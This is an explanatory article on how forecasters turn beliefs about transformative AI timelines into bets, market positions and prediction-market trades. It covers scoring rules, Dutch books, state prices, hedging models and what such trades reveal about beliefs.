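# Betting on Transformative AI: How Forecasters Turn Beliefs into Trades and Wagers, and What the Results Show

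## Background: forecasts, odds and positions

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Betting on it means taking a financial stake whose value depends on whether or when that change happens. Some people who expect it soon buy shares in chip makers. Others borrow for the long term, sign wagers with colleagues who disagree, or trade contracts on exchanges that list yes-or-no questions about the future. Economists and forecasters are also interested in these bets because odds and prices might be a better guide to what people believe about AI than essays and interviews are.

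### Timelines

The belief behind such a stake is usually an AI timeline, a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. A full timeline assigns a probability to each year and the remainder to "never". People usually quote only one or two points from it, often the median, which is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Informed people differed widely in their forecasts in November 2026. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagreed most about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning runaway improvement that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20%, and in the conversation itself at 10–20% over three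 years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The disputed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research, use a fixed stock of computing power and data more efficiently, and so produce still better systems, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this loop is too thin to justify high confidence. His median for full automation, a different and broader event, is 2040. That is still fairly early compared with an older Patel interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which opened with a segment titled "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work).

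Patel, who only hosted the debate, had just moved the other way, to a much earlier forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalled having thought earlier that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After watching AI systems work through open problems in mathematics, Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, "plausibly as early as next year". Patel repeated the 2030 date eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

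These forecasts are hard to compare. Erdil's 20% and his 2040 date refer to different events, so they are not two points on the same probability curve. Patel's "by 2030" gives a date but no probability, and a person could say it with 55% or 90% confidence. None of the three thresholds matches the definition of transformative AI above, since a machine could outperform every expert for some years before output, wages or interest rates changed much. Anyone betting on a timeline has to settle these points first.

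### Odds and scores

The implied probability of a bet is the probability at which it breaks even on average, for someone who values every dollar equally and ignores delay. At odds of 4 to 1 against, a backer who stakes $1 wins $4 if the event happens and loses the $1 if it does not. If the event has probability p, the bet breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, so the implied probability is 1/5, or 20%. In general, the implied probability is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the possible winnings.

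When two people assign different probabilities to an event, both expect to profit from a bet at any odds between them. Suppose Kokotajlo, who gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, staked $35 that it would happen against $65 from Erdil, who gives a 20% chance. These stakes imply a probability of 35%. Kokotajlo would expect to gain half of $65 minus half of $35, or $15. Erdil would expect to gain 80% of $35 minus 20% of $65, which is also $15. They can't both be right, because one's gain is the other's loss.

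The two conditions in the definition matter, though. Economists call today's price for a dollar payable only in one possible future a state price. A 20% chance of a dollar some years away might sell for 17 cents because buyers dislike waiting, or for 25 cents because they expect to be poor in that future and want money then. It might also sell for 5 cents if they expect to be so rich by then that a dollar hardly matters. A price therefore depends on more than probability, and people take or refuse bets for reasons besides belief.

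Probability forecasts can be graded without betting. A long record is usually tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in five of the days they give a 20% chance of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had given a chance below 20%, but only half the time when they had given 80% or more. The forecasts carried information, but the probabilities needed adjusting.

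Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was mainly after something else: a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they did not believe. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score, in its common modern form, is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A single forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. (Brier's original formula adds the squared error on the "no" side as well, so it gives 1.28 and 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2.)

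A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance and announces 20% expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Announcing 5% instead raises the expected score to about 0.18, and announcing 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and announces q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when q equals p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they hold, and strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if no other forecast does as well.

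A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone who knew only that frequency and forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.42. People who forecast transformative AI have no past frequencies to use as a baseline and very few occasions to score. When 2029 arrives, Erdil's 20% forecast will score 0.64 if the event has happened and 0.04 if it hasn't, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. That will rank the two forecasts on one question, but assessing calibration requires many questions.

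### Why forecasters began asking for bets

Most public claims about the future are never scored, because the people who make them give no number or no date. Asking them to bet is a way to get both. This custom is older than the AI debate. An Econlib (2013) post credits the economists Julian Simon, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan with the habit of betting on one's views. Simon's best-known bet, made in 1980 with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, was over whether the prices of five metals would rise in ten years. Ehrlich lost and paid Simon after the prices fell.

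The slogan came from the economist Alex Tabarrok. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a bet on his own presidential forecast, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published his forecasts, objected. Tabarrok (2012) took Silver's side in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. He proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds implied by Silver's model, pick the side at random, and keep the side secret until after the election (quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*).

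This scheme is closely related to the Brier score. Because the side is random, the forecaster's average gain is zero whatever probability the model gives. On a contract that pays $1, the average squared gain or loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², the same expression as before. So a forecaster who dislikes swings in income does best to publish the probability they believe, but one who values every dollar equally has no monetary reason to prefer that number to any other.

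Tabarrok later explained the tax metaphor in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*. People who talk carelessly will lose more bets, but the larger effect is that the prospect of a bet makes people think harder before they speak, which reduces careless talk. Caplan made a stronger claim at Econlib (2013), that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. A bet leaves a public record of who won. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath" includes a promise not to shame the loser, whom he considers more honourable than people who never commit to anything.

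The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed. He feared that a duty to bet would act as a tax on ideas, and suggested that scholars' investment portfolios were already their "real bets". Caplan replied at Econlib that a portfolio is a real bet only on a narrow range of tightly bundled questions. Both points apply to AI. An index fund holds companies that gain from AI along with companies that lose from it, and its owner may have no opinion about either.

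### Three ways to put money behind a view

**A market position.** A position is any holding, short sale, option or loan whose value depends on how AI develops. The person on the other side is usually a stranger who may have no view on AI at all and simply wants cash. Most positions have no settlement day for the belief itself. They pay when the holder sells, which can be long before transformative AI arrives, if enough other investors come round to the idea in the meantime. The main instruments are these:

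- A *share* is a slice of a company's ownership. Its owner receives a slice of any profits the company pays out and can sell to someone else at the going price, which depends on the profits buyers expect in future.
- A *bond* is a loan that investors can trade: the borrower owes fixed payments on fixed dates. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at today's price, and because the payments are fixed, a higher yield can only come from a lower price. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs about $82 at a yield of 2% and about $68 at 4%.
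- A *short sale* is a bet on a falling price. The seller borrows a share or bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. The most a short seller can gain is the sale price, while the possible loss has no limit.
- A *call option* is a right, without a duty, to buy a share at a fixed price up to a fixed date. Someone who pays $5 for the right to buy at $100 has an option worth $50 if the share stands at $150 on the last day, and nothing if it stands at $95. A buyer who is right about AI and a year late can lose the whole $5.

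Bond investors often look at the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation, so 5% interest with 2% expected inflation is a real rate of 3%. Investors also borrow to take larger positions. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the investor's own money in it. Buying $200 of shares with $100 of savings and a $100 loan gives a leverage of 2, and a 25% fall in the shares then wipes out half the savings. After such a fall, the lender may demand more cash, which is known as a margin call, and an investor who cannot pay has to sell at the lower price. Some funds, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, are built entirely around an AI timeline.

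The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information. If it is true, nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on public information, except by taking more risk. Someone who buys AI shares because of a published forecast is betting, in part, that other investors have read the forecast and underrated it.

**A written bet** is an agreement between named people, with stakes, odds and resolution criteria, the written rule that decides who has won. The counterparty is someone who disagrees and will say so, and such people are scarce. In a Twitter exchange reprinted by Econlib, Caplan was asked why fans of betting did not bet more, and he answered that getting the people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth". The loser pays when the event happens or the deadline passes, and the winner has to trust that the loser will still be able and willing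 to pay. Many statements sound like bets but lack most of these parts. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes an older Patel forecast, "I'd bet 2028", for AI agents that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. The forecast has a date and a fairly concrete test, but no stakes, odds or opponent.

**A contract on a prediction market.** Prediction markets are online exchanges for event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the standard "Yes" contract, which pays $1 if the event occurs by a deadline and nothing otherwise. Traders commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* explains that the exchange matches a customer buying "Yes" at 60 cents with another buying "No" at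 40 cents, and the winner collects the combined dollar. The exchange does not set the odds. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, uses this to distinguish prediction markets from sports gambling, where the gaming company usually controls the odds (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). Trading on CFTC-registered exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025, though sport reportedly makes up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume.

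A trader can sell a contract before its deadline at the current market price. A trader who keeps it may have to wait until after the event for it to settle. Robinhood's *What are event contracts?* gives the example of a US presidential election, which is held in November but often not certified until January.

Solflare's undated listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows both the appeal and the drawback of the format. It gives prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Subtracting each price from the next gives 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together. But the 2030 contract pays out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI. A company can announce this early for publicity or withhold the announcement for legal reasons, and the economy need not have changed.

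Outsiders also can't tell from a position alone why someone holds it. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes speculators, who trade to profit from a price change, from hedgers, such as an airline that locks in the price of its fuel. People hold a hedge because it pays when they would otherwise be badly off, whether or not they expect it to profit. A programmer who buys AI shares may be convinced that AI is about to take off, or may think that unlikely but want some protection against losing their job.

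To bet on a timeline like Erdil's or Patel's, someone has to choose an event that a contract or a share price can track, guess who will profit from it and when others will notice, and find a way to be paid while the money is still worth having. How much of the original belief does the resulting position reflect, and how much of it can anyone else infer from the position, or from the win or loss that follows?

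## What accepting a bet shows about a person's beliefs

The idea that a bet reveals a belief is much older than the wagers of Simon and Caplan. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it precise in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted to define "I am 30% sure" for an event that can happen only once and so has no frequency to measure. Both defined it by the odds a person would accept.

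### The betting interpretation of probability

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone would buy the ticket at any price below 30 cents, sell it at any price above 30 cents, and take either side at exactly 30 cents. On the betting interpretation, that person's probability for the statement is 30%. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) identified the degree of belief with this price, which philosophers call a betting quotient. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) connected belief to betting a little more loosely, holding that beliefs guide action and show up in a person's preferences among options, including bets.

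A bet reveals more about a person's belief if they would have taken either side at the same price. Someone who only buys, at 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens has shown that it is worth at least 30 cents to them, but their probability could be 31% or 95%. Most bets on AI are one-sided in this way, so even under ideal conditions they give only a bound on a belief.

Ramsey said that such prices should obey the rules of probability because a cunning bettor could otherwise win money for certain from the person who holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes this as a remark made only in passing. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together lose money whatever happens. In the simplest case, given in a shorter supplement in the same encyclopedia, someone who assigns a probability of 51% to a statement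 and 51% to its denial will pay $1.02 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1.

AI timelines can break the rules of probability less visibly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2028, a 20% chance that it arrives in 2028 or 2029, and, on another day, a 40% chance that it arrives before 2030. A bookmaker offers to trade tickets that pay a dollar if AI arrives in a given period. The bookmaker sells the forecaster tickets on the two shorter periods for 25 and 20 cents, and buys a ticket on the whole period from the forecaster for 40 cents. If AI arrives before 2030, the forecaster collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. Either way, the forecaster has paid 45 cents for tickets and received 40, a loss of 5 cents.

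Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955. If the prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called such prices coherent. But coherence is a weak requirement. A person can coherently put either 1% or 99% on transformative AI before 2030, as long as the probabilities for and against it add up to 100%.

Philosophers have found gaps even in the modest claim. A person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could also reverse the bets in a Dutch book, giving the person a sure gain. Alan Hájek calls the reversed set a "Czech Book". And bets that are acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. They might risk $2 on either of two wagers but refuse to take both, because they would have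 to walk home if they lost both. The entry concludes that incoherence is a real defect in how someone evaluates options, provided that their beliefs and their evaluations of bets are linked in the way the argument assumes.

An outsider who infers a person's belief from a bet relies on that link. It holds only if the bettor values every dollar equally, has no other stake in the outcome, trusts that they will be paid, has no better use for the money, gains nothing from the bet except its payoff, and faces an opponent who knows no more than they do. All six conditions are hard to meet in bets on AI.

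### When a dollar is worth more in one future than in another

Suppose a person has $10,000, and halving that sum would be as bad for them as doubling it would be good. They think an event is 50% likely. To risk $5,000 on it, they need possible winnings of $10,000, so the worst odds they accept imply a probability of 33%. If they risk only $100, they need winnings of about $101, which implies a probability of 49.8%. De Finetti recommended small stakes because they bring the implied probability closer to the person's belief. Ramsey had already noted that small stakes have a problem too, people's "reluctance to bother with trifles".

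Small stakes do not solve the problem when the event changes the bettor's wealth. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that in addition to de Finetti's condition, the person's wealth apart from the bet must be independent of the event. Losing a job because of the event can greatly change how much an extra dollar is worth to the bettor, however small the bet.

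Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which appears in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), compares three ways of eliciting a probability: lotteries, scoring rules (such as Brier's) and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If a person values every dollar equally, all three recover the probability that person actually holds, whatever else they have at stake. If the person values dollars unequally but has no outside stake in the event, lotteries still work, and the other two methods approach the right number as the payments shrink towards zero. If the person also has an outside stake, all three can give the wrong number. Most people with an opinion about transformative AI are in that last position, because transformative AI would change what they earn and own.

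State prices make it possible to put numbers on the error. For a particular future,

state price = d × p × w

where p is the probability of that future, w is how much an extra dollar is worth there compared with a dollar today, and d is a discount for waiting. For an individual, the formula gives the most that person should pay for the first dollar payable in that future.

A programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over most programming within five years. She spends $100,000 a year and would have to live on $40,000 if that happened. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending, a dollar would then be worth 2.5 times as much to her, so w is 2.5. With d at 0.8, she should pay up to 0.8 × 0.10 × 2.5 = $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if AI does take over. Someone who read that price as her forecast would infer a 20% chance, twice what she believes.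 She expects to lose money on the ticket at that price, but buys it as a hedge.

The ticket is worth less to an employee of an AI laboratory who holds a lot of the company's shares. He also spends $100,000, but in the same future he could spend $400,000, so w is 0.25. If he also believes the event is 10% likely, the ticket is worth 2 cents to him. At a market price of 15 cents, the programmer buys and the employee sells, even though they agree about AI. They would still trade if the employee thought the event was 50% likely, since the ticket would be worth only 10 cents to him. The seller would then have the shorter timeline, so an observer can't tell from the trade alone who expects transformative AI sooner.

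How much each person buys doesn't settle the matter either. At 15 cents the programmer should buy roughly 12,000 tickets, for about $1,850. By then her income in the bad future is high enough that one more ticket is worth 15 cents to her, exactly the market price. Her belief is still 10%. A price reveals the product of d, p and w, and someone who wants p has to know the other two from somewhere else. (In a future where money is worthless, w is zero and the price is zero at any probability.)

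### Chen's model of AI shares as a hedge

Investors as a group might behave like the programmer, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) works out what would happen to share prices if they did. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests for the paper. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then derived the model, wrote proofs of the propositions and drafted the body of the paper, revising until most tests passed. Chen corrected a handful of errors by hand and warns in the preface that Proposition 3, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. Chen says it holds if the risk of extinction is left out. The share prices below do not depend on that proposition.

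The model has a typical household, which sets stock prices, and a group of AI owners, whose private stakes the household cannot buy. A "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity, has a fixed probability of occurring each year. In the main version, it raises total consumption by half, a smaller change than an industrial revolution, and halves the household's share of the total. This leaves the household with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its previous consumption. Chen assumes strong risk aversion (a coefficient of 4), so this 25% fall makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to the household.

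Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends at the start, and a singularity raises their share to 32%. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level and other dividends to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay best when the household is poor. Most of the gains go to private stakes, so AI shares are only a partial hedge, but the household bids up their price because it can't buy a better one.

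Chen measures the effect by the price-dividend ratio, the share price divided by a year's dividends:

| Yearly probability of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI ÷ other | AI ÷ other if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% annual probability of a singularity comes to only about 10% over a decade, but it is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive, relative to dividends, as other shares. Most of that difference comes from the household's fear of losing out. If the household kept its full share of the economy, so that its consumption rose by half in a singularity, Chen's formula would give AI shares a premium of only about 4% at the same probability. Investors with the same timelines could therefore pay very different prices, depending on how they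 expected to fare.

It is unclear whether hedging explains the actual prices of AI shares. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, and calls the fit with the model suggestive. But many NASDAQ companies have little to do with AI, the S&P 500 includes many AI-related companies, and part of the difference comes from earnings growth. Optimism about AI profits would also raise AI share prices. The model leaves out disagreement among investors, so it cannot separate optimistic investors from worried ones.

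### Trust, delay and publicity

Someone who is 30% sure of an event, and thinks the opponent has a two-thirds chance of paying, should offer only 20 cents for a dollar promised if the event happens. In bets on transformative AI, the risk of not being paid may be highest when the payment is due, because an opponent who bet on a normal future may have lost their income as well as the bet. Delay also lowers the amount a bettor should offer, because money set aside for years could have earned a return elsewhere.

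Publicity can make people accept worse odds. Suppose a commentator bets $100 at even odds and values the attention at $20, win or lose. They break even if their chance of winning is 40%, rather than the 50% that the odds imply. Betting is worth even more to them in a community that honours people for it, as Caplan's Bettor's Oath does. In the extreme case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can rationally choose a sure loss if something besides the stake is valuable enough. People also commonly refuse bets that their own forecasts make attractive, for example because they would find a public defeat humiliating, so refusing a bet is weak evidence of insincerity.

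### An opponent who may know more

A bettor also has to ask why the other person wants the bet. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed that, under certain conditions, new private information gives people no reason to trade. Their no-trade theorem applies to risk-averse people who receive private information after they have already made every trade that benefits them all. These people may disagree about the answer to a question, but their beliefs must be "concordant", meaning that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given answer were true. If it is also common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), then nobody strictly gains from the trade, and strictly risk-averse people do not trade at all.

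Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet of one dollar. Anna wins if a statement is true and Ben wins if it is false (the names are added here). One of five findings has occurred, but each of them learns only roughly which:

| Finding | Probability of the finding | Chance the statement is true | Anna learns | Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
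| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose finding 3 has occurred. Anna knows only that the finding is 3 or 4, so she thinks the statement is two-thirds likely to be true. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the statement is two-thirds likely to be false. Both are therefore keen to bet.

Ben should think about when Anna would accept. If the finding were 2, Anna would know only that it was 1 or 2. She would also know that Ben refuses whenever he sees finding 1, since the statement is then probably true. If he accepted, she would infer that the finding was 2, which is bad for her, and refuse. So if Anna accepts, Ben can rule out finding 2. The same reasoning from the other end lets Anna rule out finding 4. That leaves finding 3, where each has an even chance of winning, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly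 would refuse. The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

People do bet on AI, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice. Some bettors have not yet made all the trades that would benefit them, so the theorem doesn't rule out a first bet between Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example. Some trade for insurance, like the programmer. Others read the same evidence differently. Patel took AI's results in mathematics as a sign that superintelligence was near, while someone who considers mathematics unusually easy for AI would change their mind less, and the two could bet after seeing the same results. And some people don't ask what the other side knows. The theorem is the strongest reason for caution when a laboratory employee offers a bet on what the laboratory will release next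 month. A forecaster who declines may have been sincere about their published probability, since the offer itself is a reason to revise it.

### What a market price reveals about its traders

A prediction market combines many such bets into one price. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked how that price relates to traders' beliefs. In Manski's model, each trader has a fixed budget, values every dollar equally, and spends the whole budget on "Yes" if their probability is above the price and on "No" if it is below. The market balances when the price equals the share of the money held by traders whose probability is above the price.

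The "before 2030" contract on OpenAI announcing AGI was priced at 44 cents in the listing described earlier. In Manski's model, this means that 44% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 44%. If they were all certain of the announcement and everyone else put the chance just below 44%, the average belief would be about 69%. If they were barely above 44% and everyone else saw no chance, the average would be about 19%. For a price of π dollars, the average lies between π² and 2π − π², a range that is wide near 50 cents and narrow near 0 or 100. The price stays the same if traders see it and move their beliefs part of the way towards it.

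Other economists replied that the range is usually much narrower. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2005) gave conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and found that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, argued that realistic risk aversion explains much of why the range is narrower, because cautious traders don't stake everything on a small disagreement with the price. Manski accepted that the price is the average belief weighted by budget if traders maximise the expected logarithm of their holdings, but noted that other attitudes to risk lead to different prices.

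Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called the dispute something of a red herring. Advocates of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, and prices can do that without matching traders' average belief. This is a fair defence of markets on elections or sport, where thousands of settled contracts show how well prices predict, but contracts on AGI have no comparable record. People who quote AGI prices usually want to know what informed traders believe, so Manski's question still matters, and traders who buy contracts as insurance make it harder to answer.

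### Donors who want money when AI moves fast

Like the programmer, some charitable donors may want investments that pay off if AI advances quickly, even if the average return is lower, because they think a dollar spent on AI safety will do the most good in that future. This strategy is called mission hedging, and the obvious investment for it is shares in AI companies.

Suppose a donor gives fast AI a 20% chance and thinks a dollar will do three times as much good if AI is fast. An ordinary fund turns each dollar into $1.50 in either case. An AI fund turns it into $3 if AI is fast and $1 if it is slow, an average of $1.40. But when the returns are weighted by the good they do, the AI fund is worth 0.2 × 3 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 per dollar, against 2.1 for the ordinary fund. This donor would prefer the AI fund at any probability above 10%, while an investor who cared only about money would need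 a probability above 25%.

The case for hedging is weaker under less favorable assumptions. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares buying a small amount of AI shares as a hedge with buying, partly with borrowed money, the portfolio that offers the best return for its risk. The hedge usually did worse under the assumptions tested. It did better when the hedging asset was very volatile and closely tied to AI progress, and when the other portfolio's expected performance was modest.

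AI shares might also pay off in futures where the money is needed less. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum question about effective altruism's donors, suggests that donations are needed most if AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in that case. If the AI fund in the example returned 50 cents in the fast future instead of $3, the donor would have the least money when it was most needed. The question also raises the counterpoint that a crash in AI shares would most likely mean AI had disappointed, in which case the cause would need less money anyway, but its author thinks the technical evidence is against this.

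Donors also disagree about whether rapid AI progress would make donations more valuable. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money away during an intelligence explosion. In a draft, he estimated that such a donor might want to give 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, put the figure at 30–50%. Carol N argued that future donors who expect rapid progress already own AI investments, so total philanthropic funding will grow faster than the investments of any one donor who waits. When many rich donors compete to fund the same work, an extra dollar does less. *We need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before the 2026 US midterm elections, adds that political opportunities are closing and that money can buy things in 2026 that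 it won't be able to buy in 2028.

In the state-price formula, this dispute is about w, the value of a dollar in the fast future. People could settle it either way without changing their timelines. A donor who sells AI shares to make grants this year may expect an intelligence explosion sooner than a donor who buys them.

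## From an AI timeline to a portfolio

Someone who expects transformative AI by 2032 still has to decide what to buy. A trade based on that date works as its owner intends only if seven other things are also true:

1. Companies and governments use AI for the work it can do.
2. That use makes the economy grow much faster.
3. Faster growth raises profits, and does not only cut prices or raise wages.
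4. Much of the profit goes to an owner the investor can identify in advance.
5. Outsiders can buy a share of what that owner has.
6. Today's price does not already allow for all this.
7. Other investors change their minds before the investor's money or option runs out.

Some trades need fewer of these. A buyer who plans to sell to later enthusiasts doesn't need the first four, because rising expectations are enough to make the trade profitable.

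Suppose an investor thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2032. If it arrives, she thinks it 50% likely that listed chipmakers will keep a large share of the profits. If they do, she thinks it 50% likely that today's share prices are too low. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. Another investor gives the same date only a 30% chance but puts the other two claims at 80% each, which comes to 19%. If both expect the same payoffs, the second investor has the better reason to buy, despite being half as confident in the timeline.

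The later percentages have to be conditional on the earlier ones. If AI spreads fast, its suppliers probably make money, so multiplying separate guesses can give a figure that is much too low. Even a 15% chance that all three claims hold can make the trade profitable on average. If the shares rise tenfold in that case and halve otherwise, a dollar turns into 0.15 × $10 + 0.85 × $0.50 = $1.93 on average, though the investor loses half her money 85% of the time.

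The claim about use has good support at one company. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went from about 950 customers spending at least $100,000 a year to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Terrats runs a firm that builds on Claude. The effect on growth is much harder to see. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. That is a yearly rate of about $44 billion, or 0.15% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. Revenue understates what customers gain from AI, but this share is still far below the scale of an industrial revolution.

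### Who captures the gains

The fourth claim causes the most trouble, because the same technology arriving on the same date can enrich quite different people. Suppose AI lets every law firm do twice the work with the same staff. If the firms compete hard, fees fall and their clients benefit. If computing power is scarce, the firms pay most of the gain to whoever owns the chips.

Chipmakers and data centers have done well so far. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, found from Anthropic's prospectus that computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, so suppliers of computing still receive about half of Anthropic's revenue. Energy companies are another possible investment. A speaker on the investment podcast Buying Into the Singularity described massive demand for anyone who works on liquefied natural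 gas infrastructure (*The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*).

The laboratories make the most ambitious claims. Anthropic put its potential market at $30 trillion. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) explained that one could reach such a number by counting what employers now pay for the jobs Claude would do from start to finish. But the expert also thought companies might turn to specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems, which would leave more of the gain with users. Damodaran reports that some businesses have already moved to cheaper open models. Large market estimates also have a poor reputation. In 2019, Uber arrived at $6 trillion by counting the mileage of all the world's private cars and public transport.

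Governments can also take some of the gains by raising taxes or seizing assets. An investor who is right about everything else could then own a successful company and receive little of its profits.

Two people can therefore share a timeline and take opposite positions in the same chipmaker. For example, Lena and Omar both give transformative AI by 2032 a 50% chance. Lena buys the stock because she thinks chips will stay scarce. Omar shorts it because he thinks AI will design good chips for the company's competitors, and that governments will cap chip prices if AI doesn't.

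| | Value if transformative AI arrives | Value if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | $300 | $40 | $170 |
| Omar | $100 | $40 | $70 |

If we ignore delay and risk, Lena should buy and Omar should sell short. Lena would buy at any probability above 23%, while Omar would not buy even at 99%.

AI shares can also be overpriced even if the forecast behind them is correct. In the same podcast, the host Nevin raised the possibility that AI is real and huge, but that valuations run far ahead of it and then collapse. Someone who believes that might sell AI shares this year and buy them back later without changing their AI timeline.

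### What forum investors bought and left out

In 2021 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people expected AGI in their lifetimes, described putting about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The user divided the money in proportion to the number of papers each company had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, treating this as a rough guide to which would build AGI first. This method estimates capability but is little help in predicting profit. The portfolio left out Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and OpenAI had no shares on sale. Other users suggested the chip-equipment maker ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC, but one worried that their recent gains came mostly from cryptocurrency mining. A professional investor advised people to ignore AGI when picking shares unless they expected it within ten years, arguing that share prices do not reflect events further away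 than that.

Two years later, LessWrong's Oliver Habryka asked three people with financial experience to help build a portfolio for a world in which AGI matters more. Their conversation became *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (Habryka, Eden and colleagues, 2023). Will Eden was a biotech venture investor, Zvi Mowshowitz had traded at Jane Street for two and a half years, and Noah Kreutter had about four years' experience in quantitative finance.

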